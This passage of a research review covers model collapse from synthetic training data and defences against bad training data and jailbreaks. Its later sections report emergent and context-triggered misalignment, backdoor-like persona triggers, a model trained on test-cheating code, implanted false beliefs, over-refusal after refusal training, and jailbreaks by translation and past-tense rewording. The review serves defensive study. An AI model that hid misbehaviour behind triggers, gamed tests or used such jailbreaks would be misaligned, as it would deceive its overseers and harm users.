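Results are worse when the number of samples per round is fixed. If each round has 100 samples and ten are real, the error settles at about five times that of the first model, which trained on 100 real samples. With no real samples, it settles at 100 times the first model's error. A developer who discarded the synthetic samples and kept all the real ones, starting with 100 and adding ten each round, would do better than the first model from the next round on. A model that recovers the truth despite synthetic data therefore hasn't necessarily benefited from it.

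Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that, for a broad class of losses, another round of training without new information can't beat the best use of the original data. They tested a small GPT-2-style model on film plots, and it deteriorated badly when trained only on its own output. It seems to have improved steadily only when a constant share of the plots were new and human-written, though the paper's labels for its conditions conflict. No condition used the new plots alone, so the experiment can't show whether the synthetic ones contributed anything.

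Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) reach the more pessimistic result in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. They consider a classifier that receives the same number of labelled examples each round and keeps all of them. Some labels are true and the rest come from the previous classifier. They prove that ordinary loss minimisation, which chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all these examples, can stall once more than half the new labels are synthetic.

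Their example is a rare kind of input that appears, on average, once in the first sample. There is about a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all, in which case the classifier has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, the classifier supplies more wrong labels for that input in every later round. If 60% of new labels are synthetic, there is then a 20% chance that the wrong labels immediately and permanently outnumber the correct ones. The proven lower limit on the average error is only 0.0025% for samples of 1,000, but all of that error falls on the rare input.

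The two analyses probably conflict mostly because they make different assumptions about how a model produces synthetic data. Bakshi and Chakraborty's model samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. If it gives the right answer with probability q, the right answer makes up a share r + (1 − r)q of the next training set, which is always more than q. The classifier in the other analysis always gives its most probable answer. When that answer is wrong, every synthetic label for the input is wrong, and the true labels remain a minority as long as r is below one half.

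A language model is closer to the optimistic case when it samples freely and closer to the pessimistic one when it always picks the most probable continuation. Experiments fit this reading. Drayson and Lampos saw by far the worst collapse when models always chose highly probable text, and in the TinyStories chains the loss rose faster when sampling favored probable text more strongly.

Amin, Bie and colleagues also show that, with unlimited computation, other algorithms can learn the truth whenever some real labels keep arriving. One of them uses the previous classifier, which the developer still has. Any label that differs from what that classifier would have given must be real, so the developer can identify some of the real labels in unmarked data. The method requires knowing the previous model and the share of synthetic labels, and a developer who collects text from the web may know neither.

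For the simpler task of estimating an average, ordinary training does reach the true value, but slowly. Halving the variance takes about twice as many rounds if at most half the data is synthetic, four times as many at 75% and 32 times as many at 90%.

### Checking the answers

Synthetic data is much more useful for problems whose answers a program can check. In the procedure that Amin, Babakniya and colleagues analyse, the model tries each training problem several times, and the developer keeps the correct answers. An outside source then answers the problems that the model failed to solve. This source can be poor, as long as at least some fixed share β of its answers is right, and nobody needs to know which ones. The developer adds all its answers to the training set with a fixed total weight, then trains the next model on all the data collected so far.

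The researchers prove that the model eventually answers almost every training problem correctly. If only one outside answer in ten is right, 74 rounds are enough to reach 99% accuracy, provided the outside answers have a small weight. The set of unsolved problems shrinks every round, so the fixed weight falls on fewer problems. This resembles boosting, an older technique that repeatedly directs a weak learner towards the examples it gets wrong.

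The proof requires an infallible checker and a model that fits its training data perfectly. It also requires the outside source to keep its success rate when only the hardest problems are left, which is a demanding assumption for human annotators. The guarantee covers only the training problems, so the researchers ran an experiment to test performance on new ones. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 7,000 school mathematics problems.

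| Training data for Gemma 2 2B | Rounds | New problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 21.9 |
| Solutions written by people | 1 | 36.9 |
| Its own answers, unchecked | 5 | 15.3 |
| Its own answers, correct ones only | 5 | 37.1 |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 5 | 44.6 |
| The same, with half the outside answers wrong | 5 | 43.8 |

This result is the best single piece of evidence for the view. When trained on its own answers, the same model got worse without a checker and much better with one. The "outside" answers came from the original Gemma model, which was given extra attempts at the hard problems, so all the new information came from the answer key. On a much smaller set of programming problems, checking also helped, but the outside answers made no clear difference.

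The wrong answers in the bottom row did not protect the model. In the theory, they do harm that the right answers outweigh, and the model scored slightly lower with more of them. If a later developer trained the model on unchecked answers, it would be back in the situation of the third row, and the experiment gives no evidence that the earlier training would help.

### When there is nothing good to select

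In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried selection on ordinary text, which has no answer key. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 50 billion tokens, varying the shares of human text and of textbook-style text written by another model. Results got worse as the synthetic share rose. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 24.3 with human text only, 30.7 with the largest synthetic share below 100%, and 46.1 with synthetic text only. On European Parliament proceedings, it rose from 30.7 to 129.8.

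Zhu and colleagues call this "non-iterative model collapse". It took only one round of training, so definitions of collapse that require a decline over generations would exclude it. Some of the damage also comes from a mismatch of genres, since training on textbooks prepares a model poorly for parliamentary debates.

They then selected the synthetic texts whose word patterns most resembled human writing, but models trained on this selection did no better. Measured with Llama-3-8B, human documents had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the synthetic ones were below 14. A filter can pick a correct solution out of eight attempts if one of them is correct, but it can't supply unusual writing that the generator never produced.

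Zhu and colleagues' alternative is to edit individual tokens in human text. They run Llama-3-8B over the text and redraw each token to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.99, choosing from the model's eight most probable options. They leave the other tokens unchanged. For linear regression, they prove that the error stays below twice a fixed baseline after any number of editing rounds, provided the edits stay limited, because editing everything in every round would amount to replacing the data.

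Editing the biomedical text used for further pretraining raised average scores only slightly, from 38.8 to 40.9 for OLMo-1B and from 56.0 to 56.5 for Llama-3-8B. If the program draws tokens according to their probabilities, a token with a probability of 0.99 or more will stay the same at least 99 times in 100. Only 27% of the tokens in the biomedical corpus had a probability of at least 0.9, so the editing probably changed fewer than three tokens in a thousand. Token editing seems to avoid collapse mainly because the text is still almost entirely human-written. The method does not train the model to handle machine-written text.

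### Weighting text by its likely origin

Developers who can't check answers might still estimate which texts people wrote. Drayson and Lampos trained a small detector to do this. It classified 95% of texts correctly when they resembled its training data, and 86% when they came from unfamiliar domains and an unfamiliar model. The researchers then drew a new training set at random, giving more weight to texts the detector classified as human, rather than deleting suspicious texts.

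A formula from Bakshi and Chakraborty shows how much an imperfect detector can do. Suppose that 10% of a corpus is real and that a detector misjudges 14% of real texts and 14% of synthetic ones. Among the texts it accepts, the real share is

0.10 × 0.86 / (0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.14) ≈ 0.41

The detector quadruples the share of real text but also discards 14% of the real text. As generated text gets closer to human writing, detectors will make more mistakes, but text that is hard to tell from human writing should also do less harm.

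Drayson and Lampos tested the weighting on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) over nine rounds of fine-tuning on equal numbers of human and synthetic texts. Final perplexity was between 1.5% and 26% lower than with unweighted training, depending on the model and how it generated text. The weighted models also beat models trained on the human texts alone. This could be because well-chosen synthetic text adds something useful, or because the weighted models trained for longer, since the weighted sample is 1.5 times the size of the whole pool and three times the size of its human half.

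*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens whole corpora instead of single documents, comparing each with older human text on three statistics: variety of vocabulary, frequency of rare phrases, and disagreement among several models about how predictable the text is. The resulting score ranked corpora by contamination fairly well, but in a small fine-tuning test the contamination did no measurable harm to accuracy, so the test could not show that removing it helps. Removing more text than was synthetic also carried a risk.

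With either tool, the detector recognises synthetic text, but the language model does not learn to resist it.

### Ignoring what the model already predicts

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, keep the contaminated data and change the loss. They observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to those in unseen text. Their method, ForTIFAI, sets the loss to zero for every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.95 would normally contribute a loss of 0.05 but now contributes nothing, while a token with a probability of 0.3 still contributes 1.20. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that are hard for the model to predict, which include more of the rare ones.

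For a bell curve, this is like discarding the values nearest the centre before fitting the next curve. In the chain that loses 1% of its variance each round, discarding roughly the middle 1% of values would offset the loss. Discarding too many makes the curve wider each round. In the researchers' simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse considerably, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

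The researchers tested ForTIFAI on two language models with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. At each of six stages, the current model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 17%. The paper's abstract reports that models tolerate over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse, while its conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times. The 2.3 figure comes from counting how many times the models could rewrite the first portion of text before accuracy on questions about it fell below 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting with the ordinary loss, and after about three rewritings with ForTIFAI.

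Results on broader benchmarks are less encouraging. When the researchers used Wikipedia text, Llama's average score on three tests fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with the ordinary loss, and from 67.8% to 61.1% with ForTIFAI. ForTIFAI was already ahead before any synthetic data was added, and the decline was about the same, so some of its advantage is probably a general benefit for fine-tuning. The results on questions about the first portion do suggest some real protection, as does the slower drift in how often the models used each token.

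ForTIFAI comes closer than the other methods to robustness through training, because the model trains on the contaminated text itself and, on some measures, is harmed less by it. It differs from adversarial training, which searches for inputs that raise the model's loss. ForTIFAI skips the tokens with the lowest loss, so the model never learns a correct response to synthetic text that it could carry into later training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues used ForTIFAI's loss function in every round, so their results don't show whether any protection would remain if a later developer went back to the ordinary one.

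## Does the bad data have to be marked as bad?

Raza and colleagues regard unlabelled falsehoods as poison. The mixture result partly supports them, because a model that learns to predict unlabelled bad text becomes more likely to write it. Other researchers reply that the model also learns how good and bad text differ, which a developer can later use to steer it away from bad text. If they are right, careful labelling is unnecessary, and filtering out bad text may make a model harder to control.

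The developer can label the bad text as bad, pair it with a correction, put an instruction before it that asks for the bad behaviour, or leave it unmarked and intervene after training.

### Corrupted grammar and the mode switch

An early argument for unmarked errors came from experiments with artificial languages. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote grammars that generate strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3, mostly 200 to 350 digits long. The rules are nested, so checking a string by hand could take half an hour, but a program can do it exactly. The researchers trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on billions of digits from these strings.

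They then took the first 50 digits of new strings, replaced about 15% of those digits at random, and asked the models to continue each string. A continuation counted as correct if it fitted the original digits.

| Errors in the training strings | Correct continuations (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 30 |
| 15% of single digits replaced at random | 79 |
| 10% of the groups of two or three digits replaced at random | 82 |
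| 5% of those groups replaced by a fixed substitute | 60 |

The dose made little difference. Corrupting 10% of the strings worked about as well as corrupting all of them.

The training data didn't mark which strings contained errors, but the models still learned what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "mode switch". They mostly continued correctly after a correct beginning, but always made further mistakes after a corrupted one if they drew each digit with the probability they had learned. Given no beginning, they wrote faulty strings about as often as the training data contained them. The mixture result predicts this behavior, because an error in the beginning marks the string as coming from the corrupted part of the data.

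The high scores in the table therefore depend on low-temperature sampling. Sampling at temperature τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the grammar allows only one next digit and the model is in its error mode. If 15% of digits are random draws from three, the right digit has a probability of 0.90 and each wrong one 0.05. The chance of getting 200 digits right is then 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. At a temperature of 0.1, the model almost never picks a wrong digit, because the odds of a particular wrong digit against the right one fall from 1/18 to (1/18)¹⁰, or about three in ten trillion.

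A low temperature works only while the right continuation remains the most probable one. Scattered random errors don't change which continuation is most probable, but a falsehood repeated consistently in the training text may. If "influenza" has become the most likely word after "Antibiotics cure", the model will write it nearly every time at a low temperature.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should include some low-quality text in pretraining. They did each training run only once. Because their corrupted beginnings were random, the result is good evidence about typing errors and garbled text, but little evidence about lies or attackers who choose their errors.

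### Hidden misbehaviour in chat models

A mode switch is more worrying when the bad mode is malicious rather than ungrammatical. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether diluting the bad examples prevents misalignment. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, marked neither, and asked the fine-tuned models eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0%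 with 90%. GPT-4.1's rates for the same mixes were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up 5% of the examples.

The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user who was bored on a road trip.

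This is strong evidence for the poison view, at least when the model is trained to produce the bad text itself. A model trained on a small amount of unmarked bad data can look harmless on ordinary tests because it has learned to behave badly only in certain contexts. Training on good examples afterwards seems to remove more of the bad behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to prompts with the Python cue only 0.41% of the time, though that was still about ten times the rate without the cue.

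### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

The best case for leaving bad data unmarked comes from pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising 4chan's share of the training data from 0% to 25% in steps of five points while keeping the amount of clean text the same.

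Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and some harmless concept have an overlap of 0.8, shifting the model by one unit away from toxicity also shifts it by 0.8 along the harmless concept. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 concepts, the worst overlap can't be lower than about 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the toy training data were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. Filtering out toxic text may therefore leave a model with a blurred concept of toxicity, which is hard to suppress without side effects.

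The results for Olmo-1B fit this account, though the difference was modest. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 4chan posts made up 25% of the model's training data. Accuracy rose much more for classifiers reading a few parts of the network, and these are the parts that matter for steering.

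Steering here means inference-time intervention. The method finds directions linked to toxicity in 30 of the model's attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) and shifts the heads' activations away from toxicity while the model generates text. An automated rater then scored the model's responses to prompts from two test sets on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Next-token loss |
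|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With toxicity labels | None | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic text made the model more toxic, as the poison view predicts. With steering, the same model became less toxic than the clean one. The most striking figure, 2.6, came with a rise in loss from 2.60 to 3.23, which nearly doubles perplexity. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 10% model under medium steering, which both have a loss of just under 2.9. The 10% model is far less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on the other test, where its advantage appears only with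 gentler steering. Li and colleagues also trained their classifiers on labelled Toxigen texts, which may have helped on Toxigen if the steering relied on the same classifiers.

The labelled model in the table was trained on posts that were each preceded by a note marking them as toxic or non-toxic, and its test answers were generated after a non-toxic note. It did well on Toxigen but hardly improved on the other test. Li and colleagues list it among their baselines, and if its training text contained few toxic posts, the comparison is not a fair test of labelling.

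More ordinary methods of later training also worked better on the 10% model than on the clean model. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the clean model at 38.9 on Toxigen and the 10% model at 27.5. Fine-tuning on good answers alone left them at 39.3 and 37.6. Steering worked best with 10% bad data, and toxicity rose again at higher percentages.

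The toxic text gave no protection against jailbreaks by itself. An automated attack succeeded on 80% of harmful requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but with 200 requests, the difference between the two steered models could easily be chance.

Nobody labelled the 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used, but the researchers later needed other texts that people had already labelled as toxic or harmless to find the steering directions. Labelling a few thousand texts takes much less work than labelling a whole pretraining corpus, so the method still has a practical advantage.

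### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups published a method that both call inoculation prompting. When the training data contain an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction asking for that behaviour to each training prompt, and removes the instruction when people use the model. The method has little in common with McGuire's inoculation, since it involves neither a warning nor a refutation.

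In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would pick up both habits. But when the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish half. The model then reliably answered in French.

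They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss pushes up that token's score with strength 1 − p. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.10. The remaining push also occurs with the instruction present, so the model can tie the behaviour to the instruction.

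The instruction's meaning matters, which supports this explanation. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, while a placebo instruction about writing code for users did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A parallel test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked much less well.

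Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other problems. In one, they trained a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more programming problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour in the untrained model usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow any of the instructions, so its behaviour didn't help in choosing among them.

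Small changes in an instruction's wording can ruin its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well to keep a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The developer also has to know which behaviour to ask for, but doesn't have to sort good examples from bad ones. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the main tasks when they used inoculation on clean data. Tan and colleagues weakened a backdoor without knowing its trigger or which examples were poisoned, using an instruction that described an assistant that turns malicious when the prompt contains "an unusual token".

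### What the instruction leaves behind

Inoculation limits where a behaviour appears, but the model still learns it. Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code without the instruction, although their broader misalignment mostly disappeared.

Dubiński and colleagues showed how easily the trained behavior can return. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same unusual format as those 90 answers. When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models did so in at most 1% of answers. Adding the instruction back to the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the original 31%. In some models, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the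 Hitler persona, so the words of the prompt can matter more than its meaning. With a different training instruction, a much narrower set of prompts triggered the persona.

The leak is smaller when a model trains on its own output. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of questions under the original instruction when it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had. When it trained on its own answers, prompts that only resembled the instruction had no visible effect. Training on a model's own output is closer to reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting for production models. But the benefit didn't appear in every model the researchers tried.

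Later work in 2026 tried to explain or close the gap. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced ordinary words with an invented "quarantine" token, which should better confine the behaviour to prompts containing it because nobody would type it by accident. However, three prompts without the token all raised misalignment, and English synonyms for it often did too.

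*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the instruction as a kind of backdoor trigger and describes another stage of training to remove it. The developer restores the instruction and trains the model to answer as it would have without the instruction. In effect, this pairs the bad context with a good answer, as model immunisation does.

### Statements marked false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labeling a false claim as false keeps a model from adopting it. Their standard method is to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that support one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then check whether the model uses the claim in practical tasks and still asserts it when challenged.

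For this test, the researchers opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the specific errors. The labels weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as a false account of how Roman concrete repairs itself. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model identified them as false, but training on them still changed its later answers.

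The researchers did prevent the belief by putting the false claims in a system prompt that called them false and told the model to pretend they were true, then training the model on conversations in which it did so. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. This method is very close to inoculation prompting, since the instruction explains the false answers. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues think that training in the chat format changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers.

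The labels may have failed partly because nothing in the training data gave the model a reason to use them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tagged statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra" with one of two random strings. Separate questions and answers about xyz always agreed with statements under one tag and never with those under the other. When the researchers later added new tagged statements without any questions, the model learned more from those with the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned which one was reliable from the questions and answers.

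But the difference was small, and the unreliable tag did not block learning. In the first stage, statements with that tag made answers slightly worse than no statements at all. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

A trained tag can also have the opposite effect, strongly inclining a model to accept false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever appears inside a special tag. They maintained false claims in 47–55% of conversations in which someone argued against the claims, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Internal signs that the model recognised a statement as false almost vanished inside the tag, but they also weakened for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt.

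### Which signals matter, and for which harm

| Signal | What the evidence shows | What stays in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better recovery from random errors, but hidden misbehaviour in chat models | Bad output in contexts that resemble the bad data |
| Label alone | Less belief in blatant falsehoods only | Belief in plausible falsehoods |
| Correction or refusal | More false claims rejected and fewer attacks obeyed | Possibly a habit of rejecting true claims and harmless requests |
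| Instruction asking for the behaviour | Much less of it on ordinary prompts | The behaviour, ready to return under similar prompts |
| Steering after pretraining | Less toxic output, at some cost in general ability | The ability to write toxic text, which returns without steering |

For attacks on a finished model, the target answer matters most, and the successful experiments with prompt injections and false notices used no labels. So Raza and colleagues are probably right that bare falsehoods are dangerous, but the benefit they attribute to the label may come from the correction. They could test this by training a model on the same claims and corrections without the labels.

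When a developer can't filter out bad training data, there is better evidence for using an inoculating instruction than a label. The instruction suits behaviours that the developer can describe in advance. The developer should also test the model under the original instruction and similar prompts, because ordinary tests will miss the bad behaviour that remains. Including toxic text in pretraining is reasonable only if every released version will have the later steering or preference training. People who download an open-weight model can switch steering off, which would leave them with a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data.

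None of these experiments tests model collapse, although a reliable mark on machine-written text would remove one of the assumptions behind strong model collapse.

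## Does protection reach attacks that were not in training, and at what cost?

A model can learn the right response to every attack in its training data and still fail on a slightly different one. Jia and Liang saw this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They took passages from SQuAD and added a sentence that resembled an answer to the question but wasn't one. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", they added "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

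Jia and Liang trained one model on passages with a false sentence added at the end, and its score on passages attacked this way rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the attack slightly, putting the false sentence at the start and using different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean. The trained model scored 39.2% on these passages, against 34.3% for an untrained one, so the gain shrank from about 36 points to about five. They suspected that the model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

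Training rewards any rule that fits the training data, even one that fails on all other data. A similar problem may explain the partial transfer from health misinformation to political claims and GPT-5.6's weaker results on attacks that OpenAI kept out of its training.

### Rewording and translation

Chat models later failed in much the same way when requests were changed using methods that take no skill. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

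In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a model to reword harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% after a single rewording, and 88% when it received up to 20 rewordings of each. Adversarial training didn't prevent this in R2D2, a model trained against machine-optimised suffixes, whose compliance rose from 23% to 98%.

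These models are long out of date, but their failure is still instructive because the rewordings were not tailored to any of them. Most of the training requests were presumably in the present tense, and the models had learned to refuse only some phrasings of harmful requests.

A developer who knows about a gap like this can close it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on other harmful requests and on harmless requests about similar topics. Doses are given here as a share of training examples.

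| Dose of refusals | Past-tense attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Every dose used the same number of refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,300 at 2% to about 900 at 30%. The over-refusal in the bottom rows may therefore come from too little ordinary material as much as from too many refusals. Raza and colleagues measure dose as a share of tokens and train on corrections, so these over-refusal rates may not apply to model immunisation, but they are a good reason to measure over-refusal there.

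Patching also works only for gaps that somebody has found. Past-tense examples say nothing about the next rewording.

### Working backwards from harmful answers

Hu and colleagues trace failures on simple rewordings to a gap between empirical robust risk and population robust risk. Empirical robust risk is the worst-case loss averaged over the training set, and population robust risk is the same loss averaged over all prompts that would naturally lead to harmful answers. Adversarial training reduces the empirical risk and is meant to reduce the population risk as a result.

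Most research has tried to improve the search for the worst-case change δ, but that search covers only prompts close to each training prompt. If the training set has no past-tense requests, a better search near the present-tense ones may never find any.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) therefore generates new prompts by starting from a harmful answer y and looking for prompts x that might have led to it. This requires the probability of a prompt given an answer, p(x | y). An ordinary language model is badly suited to this because it gives the probability of an answer given a prompt, p(y | x). A diffusion language model can provide p(x | y) because it starts from masked text and fills in the gaps in any order, so a program can fix the answer and have the model fill in the prompt.

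The training has three steps:

1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from a standard collection, the diffusion model writes 1,000 prompts that fit a harmful answer.
2. The researchers try these on the model they want to protect and keep the 16 most effective per behaviour, or 1,600 in all.
3. The model then trains to refuse these prompts under embedding attacks, as in Xhonneux's method.

In symbols, the training problem is

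minimise over θ: E [ max over δ ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ KL

E is the average over harmful answers y and the prompts x that the diffusion model generates for them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the trained one on ordinary conversations, and λ sets its weight. The part inside the maximum is the adversarial loss from earlier, so only the source of x is new.

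### What the 2Mε bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the generated prompts can stand in for the natural ones if the diffusion model is good enough:

| population risk − risk on generated prompts | ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest possible size of the worst-case loss. ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of the diffusion model's prompts and natural prompts, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common.

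The proof uses the fact that if a quantity stays between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between them. The worst-case loss stays in this range, so the inequality holds for each harmful answer, and averaging over answers gives the bound. If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2.

The bound is informative only if the fidelity assumption holds, meaning that ε is small. If ε is 1, the bound is 2M, which is true of any two averages between −M and M. Small disagreements about each word add up over a long prompt, so ε could well be close to 1 in practice, and the paper does not estimate it. The loss also has no natural limit. The researchers point out that clipping would impose one, but in their experiments they removed the earlier method's loss thresholds because the models became more robust without them.

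The bound also applies to the diffusion model's whole output, whereas training used only the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000. The bound explains why better generated prompts might help, but only experiments can show that they do.

### Quantity, quality and the inner search

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 other harmful behaviours with five kinds of attack. In the last attack column below, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

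| Training of Llama-3-8B | Diffusion-written prompts succeed (%) | Random changes to the text succeed (%) | At least one attack succeeds (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding attacks only | 88 | 0 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 77 | 2 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 23 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks (DAT) | 32 | 0 | 36 | 46.4 |

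DAT trains on both embedding attacks and generated prompts. Either kind of training alone leaves 88% of the behaviours open to at least one attack, while the two together leave 36%. Training only on embedding attacks stops the random changes but not the diffusion-written prompts, and training only on generated prompts does the opposite. For Qwen2.5-14B, DAT left 18% of the behaviours open to at least one attack, compared with 75% for MixAT, the best competing method.

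More prompts helped. Going from one generated prompt per behaviour to 16 reduced the success of the diffusion-written attack from 54% to 22%. (The main comparison gives 32% for the same attack, perhaps because the models in this test also answered fewer safe prompts.)

The quality of the prompts mattered even more. A model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of these attacks, while one trained on the 16 worst resisted 39%, with both models adjusted to answer about the same share of safe prompts. A model trained on a single good prompt per behaviour resisted 46%, more than the one trained on 16 bad prompts. The bad prompts usually failed to draw the harmful answer even from an undefended model, so training had little to correct.

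DAT clearly extends protection to new harmful requests, but there is much less evidence that it protects against new kinds of attack. Nearly all of its advantage comes from one attack, the diffusion-written prompts, which came from the same method as the training prompts, applied to other harmful behaviours. For the other four attacks, the individual success rates imply that at least one succeeded on 8–18% of behaviours with DAT and 4–10% with MixAT. The paper opens with past-tense and translated requests, but neither is among the five attacks it tests.

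Training on embedding attacks did provide some protection of that second kind, as Xhonneux had found. On its own, it stopped the random changes and also cut the success rate of machine-optimised suffixes from 39% to 4%.

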